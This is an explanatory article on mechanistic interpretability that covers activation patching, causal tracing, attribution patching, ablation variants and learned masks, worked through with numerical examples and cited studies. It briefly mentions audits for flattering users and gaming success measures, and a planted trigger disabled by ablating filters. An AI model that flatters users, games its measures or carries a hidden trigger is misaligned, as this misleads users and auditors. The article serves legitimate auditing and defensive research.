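# Locating behaviour in a neural network by intervening on its components and weights

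## What it means to locate a behaviour inside a model

A large language model is a neural network that reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training sets the billions of numbers behind those predictions, and no engineer decides what any one of them is for. So when a model recalls a fact, refuses a request or follows a formatting instruction, its developers can see the behaviour without knowing which numbers are responsible. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by studying the computations inside the network. Many of the field's methods begin with localisation, the search for the parts of a model behind a given behaviour, as Barez, Wu and colleagues note in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

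Saying that a behaviour is located in a particular part of a model can mean at least three things, and studies that locate the same behaviour in different places have often measured different things. Distinguishing these meanings requires some knowledge of how a transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, works.

### Components and the residual stream

A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer holds an attention block and an MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron), and neither block replaces the vector. It computes something from the vector and adds the result. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. If h is the stream at one layer, the layer does two additions:

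h′ = h + Attention(h)

new h = h′ + MLP(h′)

After the last layer, the stream equals the original token vectors plus everything that each block has added. (The formulas leave out a rescaling step before each block, as most analyses do.) An analyst can therefore ask how much of the final vector one block supplied. The sum is easy to misread, though, because later blocks compute their contributions from what earlier blocks added, so removing an early term also changes the later ones.

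A component is any part of the model that an analyst treats as a unit. The two most important components here are smaller than a block.

An attention block contains several heads that run in parallel. Each head uses four weight matrices to move information from one token position to another. W_Q and W_K turn the residual stream at each position into a "query" and a "key", and the match between one position's query and another position's key determines how strongly the head draws on that other position. W_V selects the content to carry. W_O converts that content back to the size of the residual stream, and the head adds the result at the query's position.

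An MLP block works on each position separately and consists of thousands of neurons. In the gated design that Llama 3 and many other recent models use, each neuron has one column of a "gate" matrix, one column of an "up" matrix and one row of a "down" matrix. The neuron takes the dot product of the stream with each column, passes the gate result through a nonlinear function and multiplies it by the up result to get a single number. It then scales its down row by that number and adds it to the stream, so it can only write along one direction.

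These units differ greatly in size. In a model with 4,096 numbers in the stream at each position and heads that work with vectors of 128, each of a head's four matrices holds 524,288 weights, or about 2.1 million for the whole head. A neuron's three slices together hold 12,288. Saying that a behaviour is in a particular neuron is therefore much more precise than saying it is in a particular head.

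The boundaries between components are not always clear. In many recent models, several heads share one set of key and value matrices, so *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which copies weights from one model into another, counts only W_Q and W_O as a head's own. Whole layers can also serve as units, as can directions in the residual stream that line up with no single neuron, according to *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of causal methods in interpretability. The choice of unit affects how localised a piece of information appears. Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so the same information can look compact as a direction but scattered across neurons.

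### Activations and weights

Every number in the four matrices of a head or the three slices of a neuron is a weight, or parameter. Training sets its value, which the model then uses on every input. An activation is a value that the model computes while it processes a particular input, so it changes with the input. Examples are the stream at the seventh token, a head's output at that token, and the single number that a neuron produces.

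Researchers can experiment on both activations and weights. Overwriting an activation changes only the current run of the model, whereas overwriting a weight changes the model itself and so affects every run that uses that weight.

The distinction matters because a component's activation depends on both its own weights and its input from the residual stream. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris" because some neurons in layer 6 respond to the landmark and write "Paris" into the stream at the word "Tower", and a head in layer 20 copies it to the end of the sentence. Replacing that head's output changes the answer, so the head is important, but the fact comes from the weights in layer 6. The layer-6 neurons are source components, since their own weights produce the signal. The head is a relay component, which gathers, passes on or amplifies a signal from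 elsewhere. Sun and colleagues start from the problem that evidence from activations alone can make a relay look like the place where training stored the ability.

### Interventions, necessity and sufficiency

To overwrite an activation or a weight on purpose, and see what happens to the output, is to make an intervention. The logic goes back to the philosopher David Lewis, whose 1973 account of causation Mueller and colleagues take as their foundation. On that account, an event E depends causally on an event C if E would have occurred had C occurred, and would not have occurred had C not occurred. In a neural network a researcher can simply run both cases. Mueller and colleagues write the effect of an internal part z as the difference between two measurements on the same input:

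effect of z = m(z keeps its natural value) − m(z set to another value)

Here m is a score of the output, such as the probability of "Paris". In ablation, the other value is zero or the part's average over many inputs, and in activation patching it is the value that the part takes on a different input.

The two halves of Lewis's condition correspond roughly to two properties that researchers test separately. A part is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if restoring that part alone brings the behaviour back. A part can have either property without the other. If two heads both copy "Paris" to the end of the sentence and one copy is enough to produce the answer, each head is sufficient but neither is necessary, because the model still produces the answer when one of them is ablated. If each head instead carries half of the signal and the answer requires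 both halves, both heads are necessary but neither is sufficient.

Redundancy is common in real models. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, points out that redundant pathways can make a part look dispensable under ablation even though the model uses it. It concludes that necessity and sufficiency hold only relative to the interventions and contexts tested. Even when restoring a single head is sufficient to recover a behaviour, that head still relies on the intact components around it. Barez and colleagues add that a circuit, a small set of components and connections said to carry out a behaviour, is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at once. By their account, a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour.

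### The recovery score

Since the answer is usually a matter of degree, researchers need a scale. The common one starts from two reference points, one where the behaviour is weak and one where it is strong. They may be two runs of one model, on a corrupted and a clean input. They may also be two models: a base model, and a tuned model that developers made by training the base model further. The recovery score is the share of the gap that an intervention closes:

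recovery score = (M_patched − M_base) / (M_tuned − M_base)

M can be any measure of the behaviour. For example, it might be the probability of answering in the format the user asked for, which is 0.10 for the base model and 0.90 for the tuned model. If a researcher copies the weights of one head from the tuned model into the base model and the probability rises to 0.34, the score is (0.34 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.30, meaning that copying that head's weights closes 30% of the gap between the two models.

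The score can fall outside the range from 0 (no recovery) to 1 (full recovery). If the altered model reached 0.98, it would score 1.1, and if it fell to 0.02, it would score −0.1. Barez and colleagues warn of both cases, and of a worse problem when the two reference points are close together. With the base at 0.50 and the tuned model at 0.52, a rise of 0.04 gives a score of 2. Sun and colleagues compute the ratio for each input and then average the ratios, so a few inputs with tiny gaps between the reference points can in principle dominate the average.

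The scores of individual heads need not add up to 1, so a score of 0.30 does not mean that 30% of the behaviour is located in that head. Two interchangeable heads can each score 1, for a total of 2, while two heads that work only as a pair can each score 0 alone but score 1 together.

### Three claims that "located here" can make

The weakest of the three claims is that the information can be read at a location. Researchers test this by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from the activations there. High accuracy shows that the information is present. A stronger, causal claim is that intervening on that part of the model changes the behaviour. The remaining claim is that updating the weights at that location can rewrite the behaviour. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the general method, which is to pick a subset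 of weights, freeze the rest and train on examples of the desired behaviour. A good edit must also work when the input is rephrased and leave unrelated behaviour unchanged.

The Eiffel Tower example shows how the three can differ. The word "Paris" may remain in the stream at "Tower" long after the layer-20 head has copied it. A probe at layer 28 would easily find it there, but if no later head attends to that position, changing the stream there will not change the answer.

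Replacing the layer-20 head's output changes the answer, so the head is a causal location, but it is a poor place to edit if it copies the city for every landmark the model knows. Retraining its weights until the model answers "Rome" for the Eiffel Tower may well make it answer "Rome" for the Louvre too.

Editing can also succeed at a component that previously played no role. For example, if a neuron in layer 10 stays at zero on this sentence, its activation carries no information about the city and ablating it changes nothing. Training could still make that neuron respond to the Eiffel Tower and replace "Paris" with "Rome" before the layer-20 head copies the city. The edit would work without showing where the model had stored the original fact.

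Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found that how well a probe can read information from an activation can differ from how much that activation affects the model's answer. They trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count black shapes on a grid. Its tokens are patches of the image, plus an extra token that collects evidence for the final answer. They ran the model on an image with two objects and on the same image with one removed, then copied the middle-layer activation of the remaining object from the first run into the second. This changed the answer from 1 to 2, although probes could recover the count only weakly from object patches at that depth. In the final layers, probes read the count from object patches with over 90% accuracy, but replacing those activations did not change the answer. Probe accuracy on the extra token passed 90% in the middle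 layers, but that token gained control over the answer only at the end.

Huang and Chang saw the same pattern across 20 pairs of images. The model was small and the task artificial, and the patched activations carried only a rough count. In a four-object test, no combination they tried restored the answer to 4. Still, the mismatch occurred in both directions, and either one is enough to invalidate the inference.

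Studies of language models also suggest that a model can represent information without relying on it much to produce a behaviour. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) examines how one model represents six types of demographic identity, such as political or religious groups, and compares those representations with real survey data. The type that the model represented most faithfully had no single-layer causal pathway in any of the 32 layers that remained significant after statistical correction. The clearest pathway was for a type that the model represented poorly. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) breaks a model's activations into simpler features and finds that many of the features a probe relies on mainly carry readable information and do little to drive the behaviour.

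### Why the answer matters

The evidence needed depends on its intended use. A developer who wants to correct a false or outdated fact needs evidence that changing the weights at a particular location will correct it. A popular family of methods uses causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to locate the fact and then rewrites the weights there. This approach assumes that a causal location is a good place to edit. Barez and colleagues caution that even a causally confirmed mechanism does not guarantee reliable control over the behaviour.

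Unlearning, the attempt to remove private or dangerous knowledge from a trained model, sets a harder standard. Transformers can hold the same information in several places, so blocking one route to it may leave others open. In that case, the model stops giving the answer on the prompts the developers tried but keeps the weights that supply it.

Auditors have the most reason to care about sources. Further training can introduce unwanted behaviours, such as flattering users or gaming the measure of success, and auditors want to know which weight changes caused them. Testing outputs can show that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one, which is a large part of the reason to look inside the model. An auditor who mistakes a relay for the source could switch it off, see the behaviour disappear on the test prompts, and approve a model that can still produce the behaviour by another path.

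## What replacing activations shows, and where it misleads

Activation patching is the usual test of whether a component affects a behaviour. A researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies an activation from one run into the other and measures how the output changes. The best-known version is causal tracing, which corrupts the input with noise and then restores clean activations one place at a time. Meng, Bau and colleagues used it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) to look for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, recalls facts.

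### Causal tracing on one fact

Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model should answer "Seattle". In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researcher saves its activations at every token and layer. In the noised run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer. Meng and colleagues set the noise to three times the standard deviation of ordinary token vectors, which is usually enough to hide which landmark the prompt names. The restored run starts from the same noisy input, but the researcher overwrites the activation at one token and one layer with its value from the clean run. The later layers then run as usual on the altered state.

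Two differences in the probability of "Seattle" give the effect of the restored activation:

total effect = P(clean) − P(noised)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(noised)

The recovery score is the indirect effect divided by the total effect. In a trace of this prompt in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001, a total effect of 0.922. If restoring one activation raised the probability to 0.462, its indirect effect would be 0.461 and its recovery score 0.50. Repeating the restored run for every token and layer shows where restoring a clean activation recovers the answer.

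Meng and colleagues averaged such maps over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. The average probability of the right answer was 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the noised run. Restoring activations had large effects at the last token of the prompt in the final layers and at the last token of the subject in the middle layers. The first is unsurprising because the model's prediction is computed from there. At the last subject token, restoring the residual stream at layer 15 raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points on average, almost half of the drop caused by the noise.

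The residual stream is a running total of the blocks' outputs, so this result does not show which blocks mattered. Restoring the output of a single MLP or attention block had almost no effect, so Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of ten consecutive layers together. At the last subject token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for MLP blocks and 1.6 points for attention blocks.

As a check, they also restored the clean stream at one layer while freezing the MLP outputs at that token at their noised values. Restoring the lowest layers then no longer had an effect, while restoring higher layers still worked. The early states apparently mattered because the middle MLPs had yet to process them. The pattern did not appear when they froze attention instead.

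From these results, Meng and colleagues concluded that middle-layer MLPs take in a vector representing the subject and add the properties the model has learned about it. Attention in later layers then copies the result to the end of the prompt. They found similar patterns in GPT-J (6 billion weights) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion), although attention in the first layers mattered more in those models. Individual facts could also differ in which token mattered most. When GPT-2 XL recalled where Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters, the decisive token was "Mitsubishi" rather than the last word of the name.

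Causal tracing never changes a weight, so the conclusion about what the MLP weights store needs a further test. Meng and colleagues ran one by editing the weights of a middle layer. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* later found that tracing results do not predict which layers are best to edit.

The ten-layer window also limits how precisely the map can locate anything, because a peak at layer 17 of the MLP map is the joint effect of layers 13 to 22. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated the experiment with windows of three, five and ten layers, and compared each result with the sum of the effects of restoring the same layers one at a time. Restoring the layers together gave a peak 1.40 to 1.75 times as high as the sum. They suggest that restoring several layers at once may block corrupted information that would otherwise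 flow between them, and that the layers may do something together that none of them can do alone.

### Attribution patching, the gradient shortcut

Exact patching needs a separate run of the model for each component and each prompt. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers with 6,400 MLP neurons each, so testing every neuron would take more than 300,000 runs per prompt. Attribution patching estimates all of these effects at once. The researcher records the activations on both inputs and then runs one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find gradients. A gradient is the rate at which the output score m changes as an activation changes. If a component's activation is a in the run to be altered and a′ in the other run, then:

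estimated effect = (a′ − a) × ∂m/∂a

For example, if patching would change a neuron's activation from 2 to 5, and m rises by 0.1 for each unit of increase, the estimate is 3 × 0.1 = 0.3. (When the activation is a vector, the multiplication is a dot product.) The estimate is exact only if m keeps rising at the same rate all the way from 2 to 5.

The estimates can be too high or too low. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated and exact scores for connections between components and found a weak correlation (R² = 0.27). On average, the estimates were about twice as large as the true effects. For one badly overestimated connection, the output changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so the initial slope exaggerated the full effect.

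*AtP* (2024) examines the opposite error, in which the gradient estimate misses an important component. When a head already directs nearly all its attention to one token, a small change in its query barely shifts that attention, so the gradient is close to zero even if a full replacement would redirect the head. *AtP* corrects for this by recomputing the attention pattern exactly and using the gradient only for the steps after it.

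Two newer methods correct the estimates more generally. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) adds a second-order term to account for the curvature, and *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) uses a small number of exact patches to correct the remaining estimates. Attribution patching is therefore useful for shortlisting components to test with exact patches. Even a perfect estimate would only match the exact patching score, which does not show whether a component produces information or only passes it on.

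### Why a relay can score as high as a source

Consider a network with two parts. The source multiplies the input by its weight w, and the relay multiplies the source's output by its own weight g. When the input is 1:

output = g × w

In the base model, w = 0 and g = 1, so the output is 0. Training changes only w, from 0 to 1, so the tuned model's output is 1. The new behaviour is entirely due to the change in the source's weight.

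Now suppose a researcher runs both models on the same input and copies activations from the tuned model into the base model. Replacing either the source's or the relay's activation with 1 gives full recovery. In the first case the relay computes 1 × 1 = 1, and in the second the output is set to 1 directly. Copying weights gives full recovery only when the researcher copies the tuned w, which makes the base model output 1 × 1 = 1. Copying the tuned g changes nothing, because g was already 1 and the source still outputs 0.

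| Copied from the tuned model | Recovery at the source | Recovery at the relay |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 100% | 100% |
| Weight | 100% | 0% |

The relay's activation scores 100% because it already includes the source's contribution. The same happens within a single model: if the tuned network's clean input is 1 and its corrupted input is 0, restoring either the source's or the relay's activation returns the output to 1. In a real language model, Sun and colleagues found candidate sources mainly in shallow layers, with the heads that gather and route their signals in the middle layers.

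*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a hypothetical model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize". If the corrupted prompt consists of two random words, restoring the neuron's clean activation is enough to bring back the answer, because that activation already reflects both the head's output and the word "Peace". Restoring the head alone fails because the word "Peace" is still missing.

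Path patching can separate some of these cases. It sends a patched activation to only one chosen later component, while all other components receive the original value. This can show whether A affects the output through B, or affects it directly while B merely strengthens the signal. Ordinary patching gives the same result in both cases. Path patching still operates on activations, so it traces a signal's route but doesn't test which weights training changed.

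### How the choice of experiment changes the map

The direction of patching determines what it tests. Causal tracing, which restores clean activations in a corrupted run, tests whether a part is sufficient. Copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda use a circuit in which A and B feed into C to show how the two tests can disagree. If C needs both inputs, restoring one part at a time finds only C, while corrupting one at a time finds all three. If either input is enough for C, the results are reversed.

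Transformers contain both arrangements. A late head that depends on an earlier one behaves like the first, and a backup head that takes over when another fails behaves like the second. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) expresses the general problem by writing a patching score as the sum of the component's own indirect effect and an interaction effect. When C needs both inputs, A's score can be zero or the full effect depending on the state of B, so neither score alone measures what A contributes.

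Patching detects only the parts of a network that respond to the difference between the two prompts, so the choice of corrupted prompt determines what the experiment can find. For "The Colosseum is in", Heimersheim and Nanda suggest that activations from "The Louvre is in" would reveal the parts that handle the landmark, while activations from an Italian translation would reveal those that handle the language. Neither comparison would reveal a part that responds the same way to both prompts, even if the model's output depends heavily on it.

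Noise also changes more than the fact being tested. Zhang and Nanda repeated the tracing experiment on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of factual prompts, and compared noise with replacing the subject with a similar one, for example changing "The Eiffel Tower" to "The Colosseum". Noise produced a clear MLP peak around layer 16, two to five times as high as the peak under replacement, which hardly stood out. They do not claim that the noise results are illusory, and on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, replacement gave the sharper peak.

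There is some evidence that noise disrupts the model's normal operation. In a standard test of GPT-2 small, the model has to complete "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Certain heads, called name movers, copy the right name to the end. On clean sentences, these heads gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.58. When noise was added to the second "John", they gave "Mary" 0.26 and "John" 0.21. Restoring the earlier heads that steer the name movers recovered essentially all of the model's preference for "Mary" when the corruption was a swapped name, but only 49% when it was noise. Meng and colleagues had found their results robust to other kinds of noise, but they had not tested replacing the subject.

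The metric used to measure an intervention's effect also influences which components seem important. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, then converts these scores into probabilities with a nonlinear function. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. Many researchers therefore prefer the logit difference, which is the right answer's logit minus a wrong answer's.

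Zhang and Nanda calculated the ratio of the total MLP effect at the last subject token to the total at the middle subject tokens. When they replaced the subject, the ratio was 4.33 measured by probability and 1.22 measured by logit difference. When they added noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger effect on logit difference. This weakens the claim that recall is concentrated at the last subject token. The evidence that MLPs contribute to recall is stronger than the evidence for that exact position.

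Probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. If corruption has lowered the right answer's probability to 0.03, patching a harmful head can lower it by at most 0.03 more. Logit difference avoids this limit, but a patch that only damages the model can lower the wrong answer's logit and look like a recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend calculating several measures and trust logit difference most when the measures disagree.

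### Patched states that the model never produces

A patch can combine values that never occur together in normal use. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* with a disc of radius r that contains all of a model's natural states for one class of input. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are both on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, about 1.41r from its centre. They also found that the states produced by three common intervention methods in real networks all departed from the natural distribution.

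Replacing an activation can put the network in a state unlike those that real inputs produce. This can be harmless, for example when the next weight matrix maps the direction of the change to zero, which leaves the matrix's output unchanged. It is a problem when the change activates a pathway that is inactive on real inputs, because the experiment may then produce the expected answer for the wrong reason.

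Grant and colleagues construct a small network in which this happens. It takes in four numbers and computes three hidden units, each of which outputs zero if its total is negative:

unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network answers "A" if the units' activations add up to more than zero. The natural A states are (1, 0, 1, 0), which activates only unit 1, and (0, 1, 1, 0), which activates only unit 2. The natural B states, (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), activate no units. Unit 3 is inactive in all four states.

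A common way to turn B into A is to add the difference between the average A state and the average B state, here (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). Units 1 and 2 remain at zero, but unit 3 outputs 0.5 and the network answers "A". The intervention produces the intended answer, but it does so through a unit that plays no part in recognising any natural A. Moving the patched state to the nearest mixture of natural A states makes unit 3 output zero, and the network no longer answers "A".

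An abnormal state may also have no visible effect in the contexts a researcher tests but change the answer in others. To reduce this risk, Grant and colleagues train interventions with a penalty that pulls each patched state towards the average of natural states that carry the intended information. In an experiment on a 7-billion-weight language model, a small penalty made the patched states more natural without lowering the success rate. The penalty does not guarantee that inactive pathways stay inactive, and Grant and colleagues have no general way to tell harmful departures from harmless ones.

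Patching a whole component can also mislead. The copied activation is natural in the run it came from, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that it may be incompatible with the corrupted context around it. When the activation is copied from a tuned model into its base model, it may also be a value that the base model never produces on any input.

### The dispute over patching a single direction

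Information in a network often lies along a direction that involves many neurons, so researchers also patch one direction and leave the rest of the activation alone. If v is a direction of length 1, and p and p′ are the amounts of v in the original activation and in the one to copy from, then:

patched activation = original activation + (p′ − p)v

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that replacing activations along a direction can make it seem that the model reads information from that direction when it does not. Their simplest example is a network that turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), multiplies them by the output weights (0, 2, 1), and adds the results. The output is always x, and it comes entirely from the third value. The first value is disconnected because its output weight is zero. The second is dormant because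 it is always zero, though it would affect the output if it changed.

Suppose an input of 1 produces the values (1, 0, 1), the output is twice the second value plus the third, and a researcher patches in activations from an input of 5. Patching the first or second value alone doesn't change the output. Patching along the direction halfway between them changes the values to (3, 2, 1), so the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The first value differs between the inputs, and the patch transfers part of that difference to the second value, which can affect the output. The direction therefore passes the patching test even though the original computation used neither value.

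Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, on the task with "John" and "Mary". They trained a direction in the neurons of the layer-8 MLP so that patching it would switch the information about which name came first. The patch removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name. After they took out the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights ignore, the patch removed only 13.5%. Patching all the neurons in that MLP strengthened the preference by 8%. Patching a direction in the residual stream instead removed 140.7% of the preference, so the model favoured the wrong name on average. After the same kind of correction, that patch still removed 127.5%.

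Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". In the three-value network, they apply the same correction to the third value, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Removing the part that the output weights ignore leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this vector retains only 20% of the effect, so the test seems to reject the right answer. They argue that the geometry of networks means a direction that represents real information will usually include some part that later weights ignore, and that this is not a sign of error.

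The 20% figure comes from using the shortened vector without rescaling it. The patching formula requires a direction of length 1, and rescaling the vector to that length restores the full effect. However, rescaling also restores the full effect of the misleading direction, because only one direction can affect the output of a network with a single output. The example shows how a dormant pathway can arise, but not whether the correction reliably separates good directions from bad ones.

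Wu and colleagues' stronger objection is to the results from GPT-2, where the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. They regard this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a task, so one that shifts the preference by almost half is significant even if it rarely changes the answer. Wu and colleagues also object to an experiment on factual recall that trained each direction on a single pair of facts. With so little data, training can find a direction that produces one particular answer and has no wider meaning.

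The two groups largely agree on the measurements for the name task. Both found that the residual stream around layer 8 carries the information about name order and that the MLP there contributes little. A successful patch along a trained direction is, by itself, weak evidence of where a behaviour is located. It is more convincing if the direction also works on examples outside its training data and if patching the whole component has an effect too.

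### Where a signal takes effect

Activation patching still works well for the narrower task of finding where a signal influences the output on a given input. Sun and colleagues use it this way, alongside their tests on weights, to find where the model restores, gathers and routes a signal. In this use, a high score at a relay is correct because the signal does pass through it.

For the name task, Wu and colleagues trained directions at successive points in GPT-2 small and counted how often a patch produced the correct answer for the other name order. The success rate was about 11% in the stream entering layer 8, 48% at the output of that layer's attention block and 69% in the stream leaving the layer. No single head in the block was enough. So on these sentences, the heads of layer 8 together add most of the information about name order, and a researcher who wanted to follow or block that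 information could intervene there.

The patching result applies only to the kind of sentence tested. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends repeating a patching experiment on new families of prompts, combining it with ablation and path patching, and patching unrelated activations as a control. If the unrelated patches also restore the behaviour, the original score provides little evidence about the component under test.

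## Removing components and masking weights

Ablation tests a component by removing it and measuring how much worse the model's output gets. It requires only one model and no matched pair of prompts, so it suits behaviours that have no obvious "corrupted" version. Later layers still need a vector as input, so the researcher has to choose a replacement for the component's output. That choice can change the component's score severalfold.

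### Choosing the replacement

Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero. Mean ablation sets it to the component's average output over a set of prompts, and resample ablation uses the output from another prompt drawn at random. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed optimal ablation, which searches for the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the constant a that minimises the average of L(output with the component fixed at a, original output)

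L measures how far the altered model's predictions are from the intact model's. No formula gives a* directly, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent, the same kind of step-by-step adjustment used to train the model. The resulting constant replaces the component's output on every prompt.

Suppose a model adds the outputs of two components, A and B, and a researcher scores each component by ablating it and averaging the change in the total. Over four prompts, A outputs 3, 4, 4 and 9, and B outputs 6 every time.

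| Replacement | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5 | 6 |
| Resampled | 2.25 | 0 |
| Mean | 2 | 0 |
| Optimal | 1.5 | 0 |

Setting A to zero changes the total by 3, 4, 4 and 9, or 5 on average. Setting it to its mean, 5, changes the total by 2, 1, 1 and 4. The constant that changes the total least on average is 4, which leaves it unchanged on two prompts. The ranking of components also depends on the method. B ranks first under zero ablation, because removing its output changes the total by 6 on every prompt. It scores 0 under the other methods, because its output is always 6 and so carries no information about the prompt.

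Li and Janson explain such differences by two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of the information the component supplied about the prompt. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement itself, either because the later layers respond as if to a different prompt or because they receive a mixture of values that never arose in training. None of these replacements depends on the current prompt, so they all delete the same information. A resampled score is an average over many constants, none of which can do better than the constant used in optimal ablation. Any excess in a method's score over that of optimal ablation must therefore come from spoofing.

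The excess was large in GPT-2 small on the name task with John and Mary. For the median attention head or MLP block, the score under optimal ablation was 33.0% of the score under mean ablation, 17.7% of the score under resampling and 11.1% of the score under zero ablation. Li and Janson also ranked the components by patching in activations from the same sentences with different names. The ranking from optimal ablation was closest to this one, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

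The choice also affects causal tracing. Li and Janson repeated the tracing experiment on GPT-2 XL but hid the subject with a trained constant instead of noise, which localised the effect of attention more sharply. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, whereas no window of five attention layers recovered more than 20.2% with noise. Windows centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered 1.7% on average, compared with 7.0% with noise.

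A trained constant still depends on the prompts used to fit it. If every prompt has the same answer, the constant can supply that answer, so even an essential component may score close to zero.

### Component attribution

A single ablation measures one component while everything else is intact. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, ablate many random sets of components instead and work out each component's contribution from the results. For one input, a component attribution is a number b and a score w for each component such that:

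output after ablating a set of components ≈ b + sum of w over the components that remain

Their method, COAR, ablates a random 5% or 10% of the components, records the output and repeats this at least 50,000 times. Linear regression then finds the values of b and w that best predict the recorded outputs. In the main experiments, on image classifiers, ablating a component meant setting its weights to zero. The output was the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any wrong class.

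Removing random sets of components can reveal components that single ablations miss. Suppose the output is 1 unless two interchangeable components are both missing, so single ablations give each a score of 0. If a researcher removes each at random half the time, the four equally likely combinations give outputs of 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the regression gives each component a score of 0.5, with b = 0.25. The fit is imperfect, since it predicts 1.25 when both are present, but it shows that both matter. The scores depend on the fraction removed. If each component is missing only 5% of the time, the two are rarely missing together and each score drops to 0.05.

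Shah and colleagues tested their scores by predicting the effects of new random ablations. In ResNet-50, an image classifier with 22,720 filters (small pattern detectors, the components here), the predictions had an average correlation of 0.65 with the true outputs when 5% of the filters were ablated. Predictions made by adding up the effects of single ablations had a correlation of 0.34. In a smaller classifier, they fitted the scores with 10% of the filters ablated, and the correlation fell only from 0.74 to 0.68 when they ablated 15% instead. They report that the method also predicts ablation effects in two language models, GPT-2 and Phi-2.

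The scores can guide edits as well. Shah and colleagues compared each component's scores on the inputs they wanted to change with its scores on ordinary inputs, then ablated the components that differed most. Removing three filters from ResNet-50 corrected a photo of a ballpoint pen that the model had labelled a keyboard. They could fix every misclassified validation image in this way, one edit per image, at a median cost of no more than 0.2% in overall accuracy. Their other edits targeted whole groups of images:

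| Goal of the edit | Images tested | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget a class | Chain-link fences | 66% | 20% |
| Help the worst-served group | Birds | 64% | 83% |
| Help the worst-served group | Celebrity faces | 47% | 85% |
| Disable a planted trigger | Images with the trigger | 37% | 84% |
| Resist misleading text | Objects with added words | 51% | 89% |

Most of these edits had little effect on other images, although the one for celebrity faces lowered test accuracy by 5%. The planted trigger was a blue square that the training data had linked to the label "airplane". Ablating 25 of the model's 2,306 filters disabled it, although those filters may only pass the signal on. Shah and colleagues also stress that ablation is not true removal. Zeroing weights pushes later activations away from their normal values, and the scores predict the effect of that shift.

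### Learned masks

Researchers can search directly for the smallest set of parts that can perform a task by training a mask, which is faster than using random ablations. They freeze the model, multiply each weight by a mask value (1 to keep it, 0 to remove it) and train only the mask values.

Gradient descent cannot train a value that jumps between 0 and 1, so researchers relax the mask to allow values in between. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, draw a random number u between 0 and 1 at each training step and compute:

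s = sigmoid((log(u / (1 − u)) + θ) / β)

mask = 1.2s − 0.1, cut off at 0 and 1

The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Each mask has its own trainable θ, and a higher θ makes it more likely that the mask keeps its weight. β controls how often the mask takes values in between. The stretching and cutting off in the second line allow the mask to reach exactly 0 or exactly 1. Training then minimises:

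task loss + λ × average probability that a mask is above zero

The second term is the sparsity penalty, and a larger λ removes more weights.

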